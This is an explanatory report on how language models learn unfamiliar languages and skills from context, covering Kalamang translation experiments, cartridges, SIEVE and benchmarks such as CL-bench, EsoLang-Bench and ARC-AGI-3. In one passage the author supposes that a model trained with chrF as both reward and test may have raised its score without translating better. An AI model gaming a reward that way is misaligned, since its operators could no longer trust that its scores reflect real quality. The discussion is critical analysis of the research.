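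The training method was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a program used chrF to score the final translation in each answer, but not the reasoning before it. An answer with no recognisable final translation got zero.

The eight answers then competed with each other:

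advantage = (score − average of the eight scores) ÷ standard deviation of the eight scores

Suppose the scores are 20, 20, 20, 30, 30, 30, 40 and 50. The average is 30 and the standard deviation is 10, so the best answer has an advantage of 2, the next best has 1, the three in the middle have 0 and the three worst have −1. The program then adjusts the weights to make answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment and penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

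Comparing answers to the same prompt accounts for how hard the sentence is. An answer that scores 50 when most attempts at the sentence score 30 earns more credit than one that scores 70 when every attempt scores about 70. If all eight answers score the same, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

For comparison, Šnajdr and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to train both models to reproduce the reference translation from the same prompts.

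### Better with the book, but not without it

The table shows Qwen's chrF scores. The average for the five new languages covers translation from English into Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin.

| Model | Context | Into Kalamang | Five new languages | Romansh varieties used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | Full material | 25.6 | 18.3 | 34.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Full material | 28.6 | 9.2 | 60.2 |
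| Reinforcement learning | Full material | 34.6 | 26.8 | 51.6 |
| Before this training | No material | 14.7 | 13.4 | 21.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | No material | 13.6 | 13.6 | 46.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | No material | 16.9 | 11.9 | 30.5 |

Reinforcement learning raised the average for the new languages from about 18 to 27, while supervised fine-tuning halved it to 9. Llama's average likewise rose from 14 to 24 after reinforcement learning and fell to 9 after supervised fine-tuning.

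On Kalamang, reinforcement learning added 9.1 points when the prompt included the language material, but only 2.2 when it didn't. Across the five new languages, the advantage disappeared altogether without the material. So the model had become better at using a dictionary and examples, not at guessing at unfamiliar languages in general.

One of the test sentences means "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold." The model trained by reinforcement learning wrote "Rustam sees and hears the sound" without the material and "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold" with it.

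Supervised fine-tuning was better for the languages in the training set. It brought the Romansh score to 60.2, but the model still scored 46.4 with no material, so it had evidently memorised a good deal of Romansh. This makes sense because a model that remembers what the words mean can reproduce a reference translation more closely and needs the dictionary less.

But the average of 9 probably makes supervised fine-tuning look worse than it is. The fine-tuned Qwen scored 1.3 on Kachin with the material and 18.3 without it. Even unrelated sentences usually share more letters than a score of 1.3 implies, so the model was probably failing to give a proper answer, perhaps by stopping early or writing in the wrong language. On Kalamang, where supervised fine-tuning helped a little, reinforcement learning was 6 points ahead, which seems a fairer estimate of the difference.

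The two methods also differed in ways unrelated to rewards. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, was ten times higher for supervised fine-tuning, so it may have overwritten more of what the model could already do. Reference translations also contain no reasoning, so the fine-tuned model probably learned to skip the reasoning it was prompted to do. The experiment therefore doesn't show which method is better in general. It gives much stronger evidence that practice on some languages can help a model with others.

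The five languages were new to this round of training, but Qwen may have seen some of them in pretraining, and Visser's Kalamang grammar was already online. Šnajdr and colleagues describe all five as coming from unrelated families, which isn't quite right by their own list, since Wolof belongs to the same large family as Gyeli, and Kachin to the same one as Japhug. These relationships don't seem to have mattered, because with the material, reinforcement learning added 7.5 points for Wolof and 9.4 for Kachin, and between 6.9 and 9.5 for the three languages with no relatives in the training set.

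A bigger worry is that chrF was both the reward and the test, so the model may have learned to raise its score without translating better. For instance, the extra weight on recall could encourage slightly longer answers. Nobody rated the translations by hand, so we can't tell how much of the 9-point gain a Kalamang speaker would notice. Qwen's 34.6 is also far below the 57.9 that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored with the whole book, though Qwen is a very small model.

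### What the trained model used

Šnajdr and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with one part of the prompt removed each time, to find out which parts mattered. They removed that part from both training and testing, so the model was never tested without something it had learned to rely on.

| Material in training and test | Into Kalamang | Change | Into English | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
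| Everything | 34.6 | | 38.4 | |
| No grammar passages | 33.2 | −1.5 | 38.2 | −0.2 |
| No example sentences | 27.3 | −7.3 | 29.3 | −9.1 |
| No dictionary | 26.3 | −8.4 | 31.5 | −7.0 |
| None of the three | 17.0 | −17.6 | 19.7 | −18.8 |

The dictionary mattered most for translation into Kalamang, while the example sentences mattered most for translation into English. The grammar passages hardly mattered in either direction. With 100 test sentences, a change of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance.

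This seems to support the finding by Aycock and colleagues that models get little from grammatical explanations. Training gave the model an incentive to use anything in the prompt that would raise its score, but the passages were probably not much use. A program picked them by matching letters, which is a reasonable way to find words but not rules, and in the Zhuang experiment a rule helped only if it was the right one for the sentence. The reward is also a weak incentive to learn grammar, because chrF gives so much credit for the right words in the wrong order. This experiment therefore doesn't show whether reinforcement learning could teach a model to use well-chosen rules.

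Šnajdr and colleagues also tested models under different conditions from those they trained in. A model trained without any dictionary, sentences or grammar scored 28 when translating into Kalamang with all of them available, while one trained with all of them scored 17 without them. Having the material during the test therefore mattered more than having trained with it, but training with it still added about 7 points when the model also had it in the test.

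### A model that had never read a word

Qwen and Llama had already learned English from huge amounts of text, which surely included dictionaries and translated sentences. *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) investigates whether a model can learn to predict a real language from its context without having trained on any language.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich trained a small model, with about 300 million weights, on 150 billion bytes of meaningless data. A byte is one of 256 values, and computers store all text as bytes. A program generated each training sequence from a new set of random rules, which they call a synthetic language. No set of rules was repeated, so memorising one would not have helped. The model could predict the next byte only by working out the rules from the bytes so far, in effect by favouring the possible rules that best fitted them.

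Each synthetic language is like a machine with 8 to 32 dials, each set to a number between −1 and 1. At every tick, most of the dials move. A dial's new position depends on the positions of two to eight dials, according to a formula that the program picked at random when it built the machine, plus a little noise. Some dials move only every second tick, every fourth, or as rarely as every 64th, which gives the machine a longer memory.

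Eight of the dials determine the output. The program records only whether each is in the upper or lower half of its range, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations, one for each possible byte. The model receives only a stream of bytes, not the dial settings.

The streams contain no words, but they resemble real text statistically. A few bytes are very common and many are rare, and what comes next depends partly on what came much earlier. The slow dials contribute to this long-range dependence. When Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich made every dial move at every tick, the statistical connection between distant bytes fell by 18 percent.

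They then gave the trained model Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, with its weights frozen. They measured its predictions in bits per byte:

bits = −log₂(the probability that the model gave to the byte that came next)

A model that gives all 256 possible bytes equal probability has a loss of 8 bits per byte. Giving the correct byte a probability of one half reduces the loss to 1 bit. The model started at about 8 bits, and its loss fell steadily as it read. After a million bytes, roughly 200,000 English words, its average loss was between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. On a typical byte, that is like giving the correct byte a probability of between 19 and 54 percent, up from 0.4 percent.

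The differences between the six languages are less meaningful than they seem, because an English letter takes one byte while a Chinese or Hindi character takes three, and some of those three are easy to predict once a model has adapted to the script.

The model also learned to predict things that aren't language. It learned to count when given a long run of numbers. It predicted computer code, protein sequences, piano music and speech recordings better than standard compression programs, which also work by finding patterns. It made no progress on the binary digits of π, which is reassuring because they contain no pattern that a reader could pick up.

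Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich conclude that the model has "learned to learn" a language. That's fair if "learn" means "predict", because the model has no access to meaning. It could read a lot of Kalamang and get better at guessing the next letter without finding out that *bal* means "dog", and it couldn't use Visser's explanations because it doesn't know English. Its success with music and proteins also suggests that it learned to find patterns of many kinds, including those in language.

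It also needs far more text than is available for a language like Kalamang. Even at 60 characters a sentence, the grammar's examples and the extra sentence pairs would come to less than 100,000 bytes. After the full million bytes, its predictions of Wikipedia were worse than those of ordinary language models, which have trained on trillions of tokens of real text. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich acknowledge this but don't quantify the gap.

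Real text did have a small indirect role. The researchers chose the settings of the random generator that produced the meaningless data according to how well the resulting model did on natural language, though this can't have taught the model any Hindi.

### Storing the book outside the weights

None of these models retains what it learns in context, so some researchers have tried to make the knowledge last by training a model on the material for one language.

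Eyuboglu and colleagues found a way to do this without changing the weights. When a model reads a text, it computes numbers for each token and stores them in a cache, so it doesn't have to reprocess the text for every word it writes. The context affects the answer through these numbers. The cache for a long text takes up a lot of memory, such as 84 gigabytes for a Llama model with 70 billion weights and a context of 128,000 tokens.

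A cartridge is a much smaller cache that does the same job. Reading the book wouldn't produce it, so it has to come from training, which works like this for Kalamang:

1. A program cuts the grammar book into passages of between 512 and 4,096 tokens.
2. The model reads a passage, writes a question or request about it, and answers. To keep the questions varied, a program picks one of five general kinds of instruction, such as asking for a summary or something creative. None of them mentions translation.
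3. The model goes through the same question and answer again with the cartridge in place of the passage. At each token, the program compares the model's predictions with those it made while it could see the passage, then adjusts the cartridge to bring the two closer together.
4. After many rounds of this, anyone with the same model can load the cartridge and ask a question without supplying the book.

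The comparison in the third step is called context distillation because it condenses the effect of a context into something smaller. It works much better than training a cartridge only to predict each word of the practice conversations. In one Kalamang test, a cartridge trained by distillation scored about 33 chrF, compared with about 25 for one trained by word prediction on the same conversations. Scores were also about 8 points higher with varied instructions than with a single one. Training a cartridge directly on the source text worked badly. In a test with a company's annual report, a model using such a cartridge could recite the report almost perfectly but answered few other kinds of question well.

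One of these cartridges was the compressed version of the Kalamang book that did as well as a hand-picked part of the book in the context. The cartridge drew on the full text, which was too long for the Llama model's context window, so it couldn't be compared with having the full text in the context. The cartridge may have made up for losing some detail by covering more of the book.

### Writing the book into the weights

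*SIEVE* describes a method that changes the model's weights. Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia start from the observation that a question rarely requires all of a long document. A model first breaks the material into small units, each a group of word translations, a single grammar rule or an example sentence. Another model picks a few units that go together, and a third step turns them into a practice question. For Kalamang, the method might combine the entries for *bal* and *koraru* with the rule about the ending *=at*, and produce a sentence whose translation requires all three.

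The model then answers the question with only those units in its context. Finally, training adjusts the weights so that the model makes the same predictions when given the question alone. The developers supply three sample questions, mainly to show the format, and the method generates thousands more.

For most subjects, the developers also check which units each practice question needs. They skipped this check for Kalamang, reasoning that a model with no prior knowledge of the language couldn't write a question that depended on anything outside the units it was given.

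They tested the method on Qwen3-8B with a 50,000-token version of the grammar and the 375 sentence pairs. These are the scores for translating Kalamang into English with nothing in the context:

| Training | chrF |
|---|---|
| None | 15.9 |
| Cartridge, with 16,000 practice examples | 19.1 |
| SIEVE, with 16,000 practice examples | 24.5 |

So the model learned some Kalamang, but not much. Its score of 24.5 is higher than the 15.9 it got by guessing, but lower than what Qwen3-4B, a model half its size, scored when translating in the harder direction with a few well-matched entries in its context.

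It's unclear whether a model trained with SIEVE does as well as one given the same material in context. Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia write in one place that the trained model can match the other and in another place that it falls short. The comparison also favours training somewhat, because the material was too long for the model's normal context window and they had to double the window's length. A model with a naturally longer window might have made better use of the book.

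I would not read much into the cartridge's low score either. The original cartridges did considerably better on Kalamang, but they used different models, a different version of the book and possibly much more training. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that scores kept rising as training went on, so a test with a fixed number of examples may have stopped too soon.

Choosing the relevant material for each practice question seems to help. The developers also tested SIEVE on a made-up shop with 30 discount rules, where the model works out the price of a shopping basket. With about 8,000 practice questions, the model got 36 percent of prices right if it had practised with only the relevant rules, and 30 percent if it had practised with all the rules.

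In the shop task, Llama 3.1 8B got only 4.5 percent of prices right with the rules in its context, and 3.4 percent after SIEVE training. Both SIEVE and cartridges train the model on answers it wrote with the material in its context, so if it couldn't use the material then, it has nothing useful to learn from those answers. A model must therefore be able to learn a language from context before it can learn it into its weights this way.

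Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't have that limit, because people supply the answers it trains on. The small translation model that Aycock and colleagues trained could therefore learn Kalamang from the book's examples.

### What it is worth to remember

The most obvious gains are in memory and speed. On average across several long-document tests, a cartridge that performed as well as the full text used 38.6 times less memory and let the same hardware produce text 26.4 times as fast. Making one took about half an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. That wouldn't be worthwhile for a single sentence, but it would be for a translation service that otherwise had to load the same grammar book thousands of times a day.

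A lasting skill also leaves the context window free. A model that already has the Kalamang book stored can use the space for a long story to translate or a speaker's corrections. It can draw on more material than would fit in the window, and its user doesn't need to have the book.

Without something like this, a model can't build on what it learned yesterday. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares today's models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their lives before the condition began but can't form new long-term memories. Such a model could translate a thousand Kalamang sentences and be no better at it than when it started.

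Updating the weights can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old knowledge as it learns new things, because the same weights serve both. To avoid this, Behrouz and colleagues propose periods of "sleep", during which the model switches on some unused weights, transfers recent learning into them while leaving the older weights alone, and then practises on text that it writes itself.

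*Nested Learning* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, includes a test of whether a model forgets one language after learning another. A model learned Kalamang and Manchu one after the other, then translated both into English. The researchers' design, Hope, has several levels of memory that change at different speeds. The version with the most levels translated almost as well as a model that had learned each language separately.

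Cartridges can also cause this problem, even though they leave the model's weights unchanged. Eyuboglu and colleagues found little harm when they tested general-knowledge questions. Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) tested more thoroughly in *Cartridges++*, using the Kalamang material and three other collections of documents. Loading a cartridge made models worse at answering unrelated questions and following instructions, more so than putting the full document in the context. Models sometimes credited an answer to the stored document when the document was unrelated to the question.

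The likely cause is that every practice question was about the document, so nothing in the training kept the cartridge's numbers from interfering with unrelated questions. Laguna and colleagues found two remedies that take fairly little extra work. One is to make about 5 percent of the practice material unrelated to the document. The other is to have a program check whether each new question resembles the practice questions and load the cartridge only if it does. The program chose correctly more than 90 percent of the time. Both remedies kept most of the cartridge's benefit.

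### A new language and a trained learner

Reinforcement learning raised Qwen's Kalamang score by 9 points, even though the training included no Kalamang sentences. The training taught the model to make better use of a dictionary and some examples, while the Kalamang itself still came from the context. A model can therefore use an ability it acquired in training to learn a language that is entirely new to it.

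The model trained on random sequences is even clearer evidence that training has to produce the ability to learn from context, and that being able to hold a long text isn't enough. Before training, its weights were random, and it could have read a million bytes of Hindi without getting any better at predicting the next byte. After it was trained on data with no words in it, its predictions improved steadily as it read.

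A person also relies on earlier learning to use a grammar book. Tanzer could learn from Visser's grammar because he already knew how to read one, but that doesn't mean he knew Kalamang before he opened it. The same reasoning applies to the model, though some people will find the Kalamang result less impressive because training had prepared the model for the task.

A model that translates Kalamang badly with the book may have reached the limit of what it can learn, or it may just have had little practice at learning this way. Qwen gained its 9 points from a single pass through about 23,600 training examples, a tiny amount compared with its pretraining. Most of the models in the earlier Kalamang tests had probably never been trained for this skill, so their scores may understate what they could have done with a little such training.

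How far such a skill carries over seems to depend on how varied the training was. GPT-4o-mini was trained only on French grammar, and the benefit didn't extend beyond it. Qwen was trained on 11 languages from six families and improved on languages from other families. The model trained on new rules every time could make some progress on almost anything that had a pattern. These experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that variety made the difference, but it would be odd if it didn't help, since training on a single grammar doesn't reward learning how to learn a different one.

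## Do models learn other unfamiliar skills from context?

A model translating Kalamang can have rules, a word list and more than a thousand examples to work from. Researchers have also tested models with much less material on other subjects, including invented laws, obscure programming languages, chess and small video games. Sometimes the model gets only written rules or only examples. Sometimes it gets neither and has to learn by trial and error.

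### Written rules

CL-bench, a collection of tasks built on invented or very obscure material, is the broadest test of learning from written rules. Dou and colleagues had experts write 500 contexts, each of which took about 20 hours to prepare along with its tasks. One context is the manual for a fictional fleet of delivery drones. In one task, a user wants drone D-998 to deliver hazardous material in gusting wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks with a nonexistent command, *force_launch_override()*. Gemini 3 Pro detected that the command didn't exist and refused to use it, but its safe alternative left out the airspace request the manual requires and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. The response failed because it met only two of the four criteria.

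The average task has 16.6 such criteria, and an answer has to meet all of them. The best of the ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.1 also graded the answers, but its grades matched those of two other models more than 90 percent of the time.

A model could learn most of a context and still get a score like GPT-5.1's 23.7 percent. Suppose a task has 17 criteria and a model has a 92 percent chance of meeting each one, independently of the rest. Its chance of meeting all 17 is 0.92¹⁷, or about 24 percent. Real criteria aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

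The same arithmetic weakens the check that the material is new. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 scores under 1 percent without the contexts, which rules out complete answers from memory. The model could still know much of the material, because a model that met three quarters of the criteria without the context would pass only 0.75¹⁷ of the tasks, which is also under 1 percent. Comparing the share of criteria met with and without the context would better measure what the model learned.

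Models did best when the context gave them a definite rule to look up. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40 percent of the tasks that required applying regulations, but most models solved under 15 percent of the tasks on invented mathematical systems. Models averaged 11.8 percent in the hardest of the four main categories, which required them to work out a law from data or reason about a simulated environment.

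This seems to conflict with the Kalamang results, where examples helped much more than explanations, but those examples were translated sentences, which contain words a model can reuse directly. A table of measurements contains nothing to copy into the answer.

Among GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55 percent ignored something in the context, 62 percent misapplied something in it, and 35 percent broke a formatting instruction. Many answers made more than one of these errors. The average input was only about 10,000 tokens, a tenth of the Kalamang book, so length wasn't the whole problem. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score by only 2.5 points.

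These scores date from February 2026, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2. Slightly later scores come from a companion test, which Epoch AI's page *CL-bench Life* describes as 405 tasks based on everyday messages, scattered notes and records of people's activity. GPT-5.5 did best with 22.2 percent, according to besthub.dev's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?*, and twelve models averaged 14.5 percent. However, making sense of someone's messages isn't quite a new skill, and the marking is just as strict. When the researchers accepted answers that met only some of the criteria, every model's score rose.

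### A programming language and its manual

Programming languages avoid the marking problem, because a program either produces the right output or doesn't. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five languages that people invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. They include Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any effect, and Shakespeare, in which a program looks like the script of a play.

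Brainfuck has just eight commands, which move along a row of numbered cells and change the number in each by one. To add the number in one cell to the number in the next, you write:

```
[->+<]
```

The code inside the brackets repeats until the first cell reaches zero. Each time, the program subtracts one from the first cell, moves right, adds one, and moves back. In Python, the whole loop would be something like `b = a + b`.

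Sharma and Chopra counted about 685,000 public projects labelled as Python on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare, two rarely used programming languages. They gave five models 80 problems, with the language's documentation in the prompt. The best models solved all 80 in Python, but GPT-5.4 solved only two in Brainfuck. No model solved any of the medium or harder problems in any of the five rarely used languages tested, even with up to five rounds of error messages and corrections. The highest score in those languages under any conditions was 11.2 percent.

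The Python result rules out that the problems were too hard. But these languages are deliberately awkward as well as unfamiliar, so the result doesn't show that unfamiliarity was the obstacle. A person who understood Brainfuck perfectly would still find it miserable to write a sorting program in it. The errors suggest that both unfamiliarity and awkwardness contributed. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, most of GPT-5.4's programs broke the language's rules and wouldn't run. In Brainfuck and in Befunge-98, where a program is laid out on a grid, most programs were valid but often did the wrong thing.

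Having few public programs doesn't make a programming language completely new to a model, either. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests models on Form, a language that physicists use for very long algebraic calculations. Without documentation, no model wrote a single valid program on two of the three sets of tasks. On the third set, which was closer to general symbolic programming and depended less on Form's idioms, GLM-5.3 completed 46.9 percent and two other models about 40 percent. The models therefore knew some Form despite failing the first two sets, and a model that scores low on Kalamang without the book may likewise know some of the language.

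### Examples without the rules

Sharma and Chopra also tried adding three solved programs to the prompt. This raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. They contrast this result with an earlier experiment on Pyth, a language derived from Python, where examples raised accuracy from 16.7 to 30.8 percent. Starting from something similar helps, as it did when GPT-5.1 translated disguised languages by way of a close relative.

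Linguistics olympiads, which are competitions for school pupils, set puzzles that rely on examples alone. A typical puzzle gives some words or sentences from an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to work out the rules. In a very easy example from Turkish, *ev* means "house", *evler* means "houses" and *evde* means "in the house". A solver can work out from these that *evlerde* means "in the houses", without knowing any Turkish or using a grammar book. Such puzzles would be a good test of whether a model can infer a rule, because the setters make sure that the examples contain everything the solver needs. But past puzzles and their solutions are online, so a model might solve an old one from memory.

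Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, avoided the problem by generating some of their data and collecting the rest from recent events. Six of their tasks involve learning a pattern from many observations:

| Task | What the model has to learn | Score with no learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | How each of two simulated players chooses a move | Give each move a one-third chance |
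| Ranking papers | How much a reviewer cares about five qualities, such as novelty | Leave the papers in their original order |
| Market data | How unlabelled numbers relate to the next price movement | Always pick "no movement" |
| Social media | How posts relate to the next price movement | Always pick "no movement" |
| Chess | How a particular top player tends to move | Pick a random legal move |
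| World events | How likely an event is, given news and past outcomes | Use the prediction market's price, or 50 percent if there is none |

A simulated rock-paper-scissors player might tend to repeat a winning move and change after losing. The model reads a long record of games and estimates the chance of each next move. Its score is

1 − √(1 − Σ√(p × q))

where p is the true probability of a move, q is the model's estimate, and the sum covers all three moves. If the true probabilities are 70, 20 and 10 percent, someone who learned nothing and guessed a third for each would score 0.72 out of 1. A respectable-looking score can therefore mean very little, and Yen and colleagues were right to report a baseline alongside it.

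With 512,000 tokens of input, many leading models barely beat these baselines, especially at forecasting. They did much better with shorter inputs, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Yen and colleagues put the six tasks on a common scale, where zero is the average across all models and lengths. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 1.2 and 1.6 standard deviations above zero, while the baselines stayed close to zero. So the leading models did pick up patterns, but they had trouble doing so in very long inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol did somewhat worse with 128,000 tokens than with 8,000, even though more observations should make a pattern easier to find.

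The baselines also vary a lot in difficulty. A prediction market's price combines the judgement of everyone who has bet on the question, so a model that matches it is forecasting quite well. Financial markets may contain almost no pattern, which would limit anyone's score. In chess, the baseline is too easy. A random legal move is usually bad, so a model that knows how to play could beat it without looking at the player's earlier games. Comparing the model's scores with and without those games would show how much it had learned about the player.

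But some failures were clearly due to the model itself. On one of the market questions, GPT-OSS-120B inferred a rule from two examples where the answer matched the last number, and ignored the rest of the input. Several open models trained to reason at length did worse than the versions without that training. They often reached their output limit before giving an answer, or settled on a simple but wrong pattern.

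### Trying things and seeing what happens

GPT-5.4 did far better in Brainfuck when it could work as a programmer does. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave six models a workspace where they could edit files, run programs and submit solutions to hidden tests. They used four of the five EsoLang-Bench languages, leaving out Unlambda. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7 percent of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9 percent, and the weakest model, Kimi K2.5, solved 11.3 percent, according to *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026).

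In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest models often avoided writing the language by hand. They wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, then corrected those programs until the code worked. For example, a model could write a Python function that prints `[->+<]` whenever it needs to add two cells, so it doesn't have to write out the symbols each time. When the researchers banned this approach, scores fell sharply.

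GPT-5.4 had to know exactly what each Brainfuck command does, or its Python programs would have produced nonsense. But it used Python to handle most of what makes Brainfuck difficult, so this is largely combination, relying on a skill the model already had. A human programmer might well do the same. Written advice based on the strategy made little difference to the weaker models, so knowing about the method wasn't enough for them to carry it out.

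Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, tested a more practical language, Cangjie, which Huawei released in June 2024. They adapted 155 standard programming problems to it and gave three models increasing amounts of help. These are the percentages solved:

| Help | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Max | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 7.7 | 45.2 |
| One search of the documentation | 40.0 | 46.5 | 59.4 |
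| Repeated searches | 47.1 | 52.9 | 65.8 |
| Browsing, searching and running code | 63.2 | 73.5 | 81.9 |

A single search gave DeepSeek and Qwen most of their improvement, so written documentation can be very useful when a language resembles ones the model knows. Running code helped further. When Shen and colleagues removed code execution but left Qwen its other tools, its score fell from 73.5 to 53.5. Part of the benefit may have come from extra attempts, because a model could submit a program, see whether it passed some of the tests, and try again.

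Claude solved 45.2 percent of the problems without help, although Shen and colleagues describe Cangjie as a language that even advanced models have hardly seen. Claude had evidently learned some Cangjie in training, probably because the language had been public for over a year. The gains for DeepSeek and Qwen are much better evidence of learning from context.

The small turn-based games in ARC-AGI-3 don't even come with instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, it reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every game and that leading models scored under 1 percent.

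Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). The gap of almost 30 points between Astra's two scores shows that such a test measures the software around a model as well as the model.

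ARC-AGI-3 gives the player no rules to read and no solved games to copy, so success on it is strong evidence that a model can work out how something new behaves by interacting with it. Developers may have trained these models on similar games, which would have made them better at exploring, but the models would still have had to discover the rules of each new game.

### Measuring what experience adds

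A model that does well on the fortieth problem in a series may simply have been good at such problems from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate the two by running every system twice. In one run it remembers the earlier problems, and in the other it meets each problem fresh. (Their test also goes by the name CL-bench, but it has nothing to do with the one by Dou and colleagues.)

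In one task, the model answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with deliberately obscure labels. A column called *vrf* records whether a purchase was verified, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for some other products. The model can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns a higher reward for using fewer. Once it learns what *vrf* means, it shouldn't need to check again. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

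The researchers calculate how much the experience helped like this:

gain = (reward with memory − reward without) ÷ (highest possible reward − reward without)

If a system averages a reward of 0.2 without memory and 0.4 with it, and the highest possible reward is 1, it gains 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, or 25 percent. Dividing by the possible gain stops a system from looking like a poor learner just because it started out well.

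Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain across six subjects, 25.4 percent, with the full record of earlier problems in its context. It improved clearly at predicting sales and at mapping which radio channels were in use. It gained very little at poker, at working in an unfamiliar codebase, or at drawing conclusions from disease studies, where correlations seem to have misled it.

Special memory tools didn't help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 18.2 percent when it kept its own notes. GPT-5.4 gained 8.6 percent with ACE, a system that maintains a written playbook of lessons, and 20.1 percent with the plain record. Notes can leave out what matters later or preserve a mistake. Asawa and colleagues often saw models form a wrong belief early and stick to it even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

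The gain of 25.4 percent is measured on a scale that runs up to the highest possible reward. Even an ideal learner would fall short of that, because it has to make some mistakes before it has anything to learn from, so the figure doesn't mean that the model learned a quarter of what a person would. It does show that experience made a real difference, which a score from a single run could not.

### Which low scores are already old?

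The tests differ in which easier explanations they exclude, and some of their best-known scores are out of date:

| Test | What it rules out | What it leaves open | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL-bench | Complete answers from memory | Partial knowledge, and failures for small omissions | 23.7% in February 2026 |
| EsoLang-Bench | Problems that are too hard in any language | Whether the language is unfamiliar or just awkward | 11.2% in March 2026, but 99.7% later with a full workspace |
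| Cangjie | Much prior knowledge, for two of three models | Extra attempts after failed tests | 81.9% in February 2026, by the model that already knew some |
| LEAPS | Memorised answers | Existing skill at chess or forecasting | Close to the baselines on very long inputs in October 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Following instructions or copying examples | Practice on similar games | Under 1% in March 2026, 79% on the standard setup in November |
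| Continual Learning Bench | Ability the system has without experience | How much an ideal learner could gain | 25.4% gain in June 2026 |

The early scores on EsoLang-Bench and ARC-AGI-3 are no longer good measures of what models can do. On EsoLang-Bench, a model that had solved almost none of the problems solved nearly all of them once it had better tools. On ARC-AGI-3, scores rose from under 1 percent to well over half in eight months as newer models were tested.

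The CL-bench and Continual Learning Bench scores also come from models that their developers have since replaced. Today's models may not do as badly, but it would be a guess to say they have improved as much as they did on ARC-AGI-3. In a game, the player can see when a move has failed, but nothing in the drone manual showed Gemini 3 Pro that it had forgotten the airspace request, so it had no reason to check.

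The LEAPS results, which include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, are the most recent of the low scores. They are the best current evidence that models still have trouble finding a pattern in a very large number of observations, even when they can retrieve a single fact from the same amount of text almost perfectly.

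## Is learning from context more than recalling training?

A model that can translate Kalamang only with a book is clearly getting something from the book. The book might give the model a new ability or only point to abilities it already had. Researchers have several theories about this, which lead to different expectations about a new language.

### Choosing among familiar tasks

Documents tend to follow patterns. A short biography, for example, usually moves from name to nationality to occupation, so a model predicts the next word better if it has identified the kind of document. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that in-context learning happens when a model makes the same kind of inference about its prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the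 highest probability to "Polish". The examples only show GPT-3 which familiar pattern to continue and give it no information about Curie.

In this theory, a prediction is an average over all the tasks the model knows, and a task counts for more if it fits the context better:

p(next word | context) = sum over tasks of p(next word | task, context) × p(task | context)

By Bayes' rule, a task's share in the average, p(task | context), is proportional to the product of how common the task was in training and how likely the context is given that task.

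Suppose a model knows only two kinds of language. In one, the verb comes in the middle in 90 percent of sentences and last in 10 percent. In the other, the percentages are reversed. Most of the training text was like English, so the model initially gives the verb-middle kind a probability of 80 percent. It then reads three sentences with the verb at the end, such as *Bal se sorat koraru*.

| Verb-last sentences read | Share of verb-middle language | Share of verb-last language | Chance that the next sentence has the verb last |
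|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 26% |
| 1 | 31% | 69% | 65% |
| 2 | 5% | 95% | 86% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 90% |

For the last row, the verb-middle language gets 0.8 × 0.1³ = 0.0008 and the verb-last language gets 0.2 × 0.9³ = 0.1458, which is 99.5 percent of the total. After three sentences, the prediction is therefore 0.995 × 90 percent plus 0.005 × 10 percent, or about 90 percent, despite the strong initial expectation of English word order.

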